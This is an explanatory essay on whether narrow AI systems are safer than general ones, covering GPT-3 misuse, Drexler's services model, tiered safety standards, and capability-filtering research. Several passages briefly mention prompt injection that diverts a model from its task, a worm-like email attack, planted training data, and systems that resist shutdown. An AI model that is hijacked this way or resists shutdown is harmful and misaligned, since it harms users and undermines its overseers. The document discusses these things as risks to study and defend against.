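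Good coverage also makes it easier to set an upper limit on the harm a system could do. A system that succeeds at everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond can't help with a dangerous task of difficulty 8, but one with the same capability and a flatter curve might. But Burden and Hernández-Orallo point out that a more general system of the same capability does worse on hard tasks, where mistakes may be more dangerous. So whether better coverage reduces risk at a fixed capability depends on whether misuse or errors are the greater concern.

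Breadth makes testing harder partly because skills combine. Ten skills form 45 pairs, but 1,000 skills form 499,500. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, distinguish "menu" systems, which have a fixed repertoire of tasks, from general systems. Testers can at least test each task on a menu system, but they have to guess what people will ask a general system to do.

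OpenAI's early experience with GPT-3 shows how such guesses can go wrong. When OpenAI began giving outside developers access in June 2020, its rules and monitoring focused on the risks it expected, such as misleading political content. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of people who tried to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses, and others were more common than it had expected.

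OpenAI had also misjudged what form misuse would take. It limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier influence campaigns had used long articles, but a pilot study found that the limits had little effect on violations of its rules. The company came to think that short, misleading posts might be the greater risk. It also found that academic tests often did not reflect the misuse it saw in practice.

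The account doesn't break down the cases or compare the model with a narrower product, so we can't tell how much of the surprise came from the model's breadth. It does show that a model can have many harmful uses without being a good general assistant. Volunteers in the 2022 experiment found the same family of models unhelpful for most of their everyday tasks. A spammer can generate 100 messages and discard 90, but a person who needs one correct price can't tolerate that failure rate. Unforeseen uses can also be beneficial. OpenAI mentions developers who used the model to combine large amounts of written feedback, which had not been feasible before.

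### Services instead of one general agent

One response to these problems is to avoid building a single system that does everything. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task. One of these tasks is developing new services, so the collection as a whole can become as general as any single agent.

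Drexler's main example, translation, shows that a narrow task can benefit from broad knowledge. A translation system turns one text into another and then stops. It would translate better with knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, and a developer who optimised it for quality and speed would direct all that knowledge towards translating. Drexler argues that such a task gives a system no reason to seek resources or protect itself, however broad its knowledge. Those aims are useful mainly to systems with open-ended, long-term goals.

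Splitting the work between services also gives developers more ways to check it. They can test each service separately, restrict the information it receives and keep the finished version from changing. They can also have independently built systems look for faults in each other's proposals. Drexler thinks this would be harder with several powerful general agents, which might reason so similarly that they would not be independent checks.

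However, the task limits have to hold in practice. If the translation service is a language model that accepts any text, users may find instructions that make it do something else, as players of the GPT-3 game AI Dungeon did. This problem has become more important because specialised products often rely on general models. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that the best systems for mathematics and programming also know about Roman history and home cooking. A company that builds a coding service on such a model can't rely on the model's lack of knowledge to keep it to coding.

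Drexler acknowledges that AI services could still help people build dangerous agents, give criminals better tools, or make entertainment more addictive. Services that interact might also behave like an agent that nobody designed. He sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents.

### Tiers based on three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, by which he means competence at cognitive tasks. He wants governments to prevent systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable people. His proposed measures include caps on computing power and strict liability for harm. He would encourage "tool AI", powerful systems that lack at least one of the three properties or that people can otherwise control.

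The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) turns this idea into a set of tiers. For the first four tiers, regulators would count how many of the three properties a system has to a high degree.

| Tier | Systems | Required for training | Required for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
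| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved assessment that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety plan | Formal proof that the system meets its specifications |
| 4 | Over 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited for now | Prohibited for now |

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is in Tier 1 because it is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. GPT-3 is also in Tier 1 because it is general but not very competent. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, is in Tier 2 because it is both general and intelligent. Under the proposal, a system that is only general therefore faces only an audit, which makes sense if the danger lies in the combination of these traits.

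The classification is less convincing for MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns board and video games. The institute lists it as both general and intelligent, in the same tier as o3. MuZero's learning method is general, but each trained copy plays one game. A regulator who classified a trained copy by its learning method could require the developer of a chess program to prove that the program was unlikely to cause major harm.

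Developers can also connect systems from lower tiers. Suppose a simple program runs for days without supervision and passes every difficult decision to o3. The program is only autonomous, but o3 is general and intelligent, so together they have all three properties. Regulators would have to classify the combination, and perhaps reclassify it whenever someone added a component.

The formal proof required in Tier 3 would have to show, among other things, that a system will never resist being turned off. The institute expects AI to make such proofs easier by writing programs together with proofs that they are correct. But a proof requires a precise statement of what the system should do. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that for many tasks such a statement might take more than a million lines of code, and that for others, such as moderating hate speech, people can't agree on what it should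 contain. They suggest that when nobody can specify the right answer, people should at least specify who decides and how, as constitutions do for laws.

### Specialisation and security

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue more broadly for specialised systems, largely on computer security grounds. General models need very varied training data, usually from across the web, which makes it harder to notice text that an attacker has planted or that should have stayed private. Models with more parameters are harder to protect against both problems. Accepting longer inputs makes models more useful but also gives attackers more room to work around their safeguards.

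Only the point about varied data is about generality. The others are about size, and a specialised system can also be enormous. El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves cite recommendation systems with trillions of parameters that only choose content.

They also recommend building complex software from separate modules, each with only the access it needs. One example of a good module is SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Because it does only this, researchers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and a great deal of other software relies on it. A module that summarises documents needs access to the documents but not to the internet or the camera, so an attacker who took it over could reach only the documents.

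A company can restrict a general model's access in the same way, but it is harder to decide which access is unnecessary. An assistant that might have to book a flight, edit a spreadsheet or answer an email might plausibly need access to almost everything. Restricting a module's access is also not enough if other software accepts its output without checking it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention an attack in which a language model that answers email could spread a malicious message to other users.

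One statistical argument favors learning from all kinds of data at once. In the 1950s, Charles Stein found that when someone estimates three or more unrelated averages, adjusting all the estimates together gives a lower total expected error than making each one separately. El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss this argument and reply that it ignores how much computation this takes and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. The argument is also weaker than it first appears, because a joint method can have a lower total error and still do worse on the one estimate that a specialist cares about.

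### Training a narrow model from scratch

Whether narrow systems can replace general ones depends partly on whether developers can make good narrow systems. Michaud and colleagues tested this with small neural networks and an artificial task. Each input was a string of 64 ones and zeros, plus four switches, each assigned to a different set of four positions in the string. When one switch was on, the network had to compute whether the number of ones in that switch's four positions was odd or even. When all four were on, it had to do the same for all 16 positions together.

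They wanted the networks to learn one narrow skill, the 16-position task. They trained 40 networks on that task alone and another 40 on a mixture of it and the four simpler tasks. The 16-position task made up only a fifth of the examples in the mixture.

| Training | Networks that learned the 16-position task |
|---|---|
| That task only | 0 of 40 |
| That task and the four simpler ones | 27 of 40 |

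Each network had up to two billion examples, but most of those that succeeded needed no more than 200 million, probably because they first learned the four simple tasks and then combined the results. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but almost 500 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that starts with the four-position sets doesn't have to search for the 16-position set directly.

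This result shows that broad training is sometimes necessary in practice for a narrow skill, but not how often. Michaud and colleagues describe the task as fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a large text corpus. The four simpler tasks were also closely related to the narrow one. A developer building a narrow model for medical diagnosis might therefore need to train it on biology and ordinary language, but not on cooking.

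### Removing skills from a general model

A developer can also start with a general model and remove what it doesn't need. Ideally, each skill would have its own group of neurons, so that deleting a group would delete only that skill. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of tasks and tried to keep the skill for one while removing the skill for the other. They deleted the neurons that mattered least to the skill they wanted, then retrained the networks briefly.

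The skills often shared neurons, though the extent of the overlap varied from network to network. Even after the team had deleted as much as it could without losing the wanted skill, a little retraining often brought back part of the unwanted one. The team got better results by first training the network with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero. In the network it used to illustrate this, the team could then delete more neurons, and the unwanted skill did not return.

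Michaud and colleagues also compared ways of making small, narrow models, using handwritten digits and language models. Methods that delete parts of a larger model seemed to work better than distillation or training from scratch, though the researchers call this finding tentative. A low score on an unwanted skill does not prove that the skill is gone, so safety testers also have to try to restore it.

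*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* found a cleaner separation in language models.

In a 2026 study, researchers deleted model weights that mattered for harmful answers and protected those that mattered for general ability. They chose the settings that kept the most accuracy on trivia questions while holding a harmfulness score below 0.1. They wanted to show that harmful and harmless capabilities can be separated, not to make a model as safe as possible. But trivia is a limited test of general ability, and a model that has stopped writing harmful answers may still have the knowledge needed to write them.

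Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that it is very hard to remove a capability once a model has it. They instead kept their models from learning one. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to leave related subjects such as biology intact. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text, and the models did not learn to predict those tokens.

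Filtering tokens is more precise than discarding whole documents, because a model can learn from short passages in documents that are mostly about something else. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford tested both methods on medical text, using models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they replaced medical tokens with a placeholder, an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model with less than 1/7,000 of the training computation. When they discarded whole documents instead, the unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the computation.

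The filtered models scored about the same as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. They were also ten times as resistant to an attacker's retraining as a model treated with a leading method for removing knowledge after training. The effect of filtering grew with model size, but even the largest models were tiny by 2026 standards. Medicine may also be easier to separate from biology than weapons knowledge is from ordinary chemistry.

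Filtering also leaves a model general in most respects. It creates one deliberate gap in the model's abilities, which is much easier than producing a model that can do only one thing. Such a gap may be enough for a developer worried about a particular misuse.

### Costs and harms of narrower systems

If a narrow model has to be made from a general one, a developer still has to pay the full cost of training the general model and keep it secure. Narrowing would reduce the risk from the models people use, but not the risk that someone steals or misuses the original. Training a model on filtered data from the start avoids this problem, but the developer has to decide what to leave out before knowing what users will need.

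The Future of Life Institute argues that tools built for specific problems could deliver almost all the benefits that people expect from AGI. It cites safer roads, better cancer diagnosis and AlphaFold. All three involve large problems with clear measures of success, so a dedicated tool is worth the expense. But much of what people now ask language models to do, such as rewriting an awkward email or explaining a letter from a landlord, is too small to justify a dedicated tool, and people with many such tasks would not want a separate product for each.

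This is a strong objection to replacing every general model with narrow ones, but a weaker objection to the institute's proposal, because a general assistant that is not autonomous could still be legal in Tier 1 or 2. The main loss would be general systems that do long tasks without supervision. How much that matters depends on how often it would be practical for a person to supervise the work. The trials of people working with models suggest that supervision can take up much of the time a model saves.

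Narrow systems can also do serious harm. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a recommendation algorithm can threaten democracies just by suggesting content, if it amplifies hate speech that people then act on. A program that could only design poisons would be neither general nor autonomous, so it would be in Tier 1 and need only an audit, while a chess-playing copy of MuZero might be in Tier 2. A regulator who wanted to prevent poisonings would need a rule about the ability to design poisons, whatever else the program could do.
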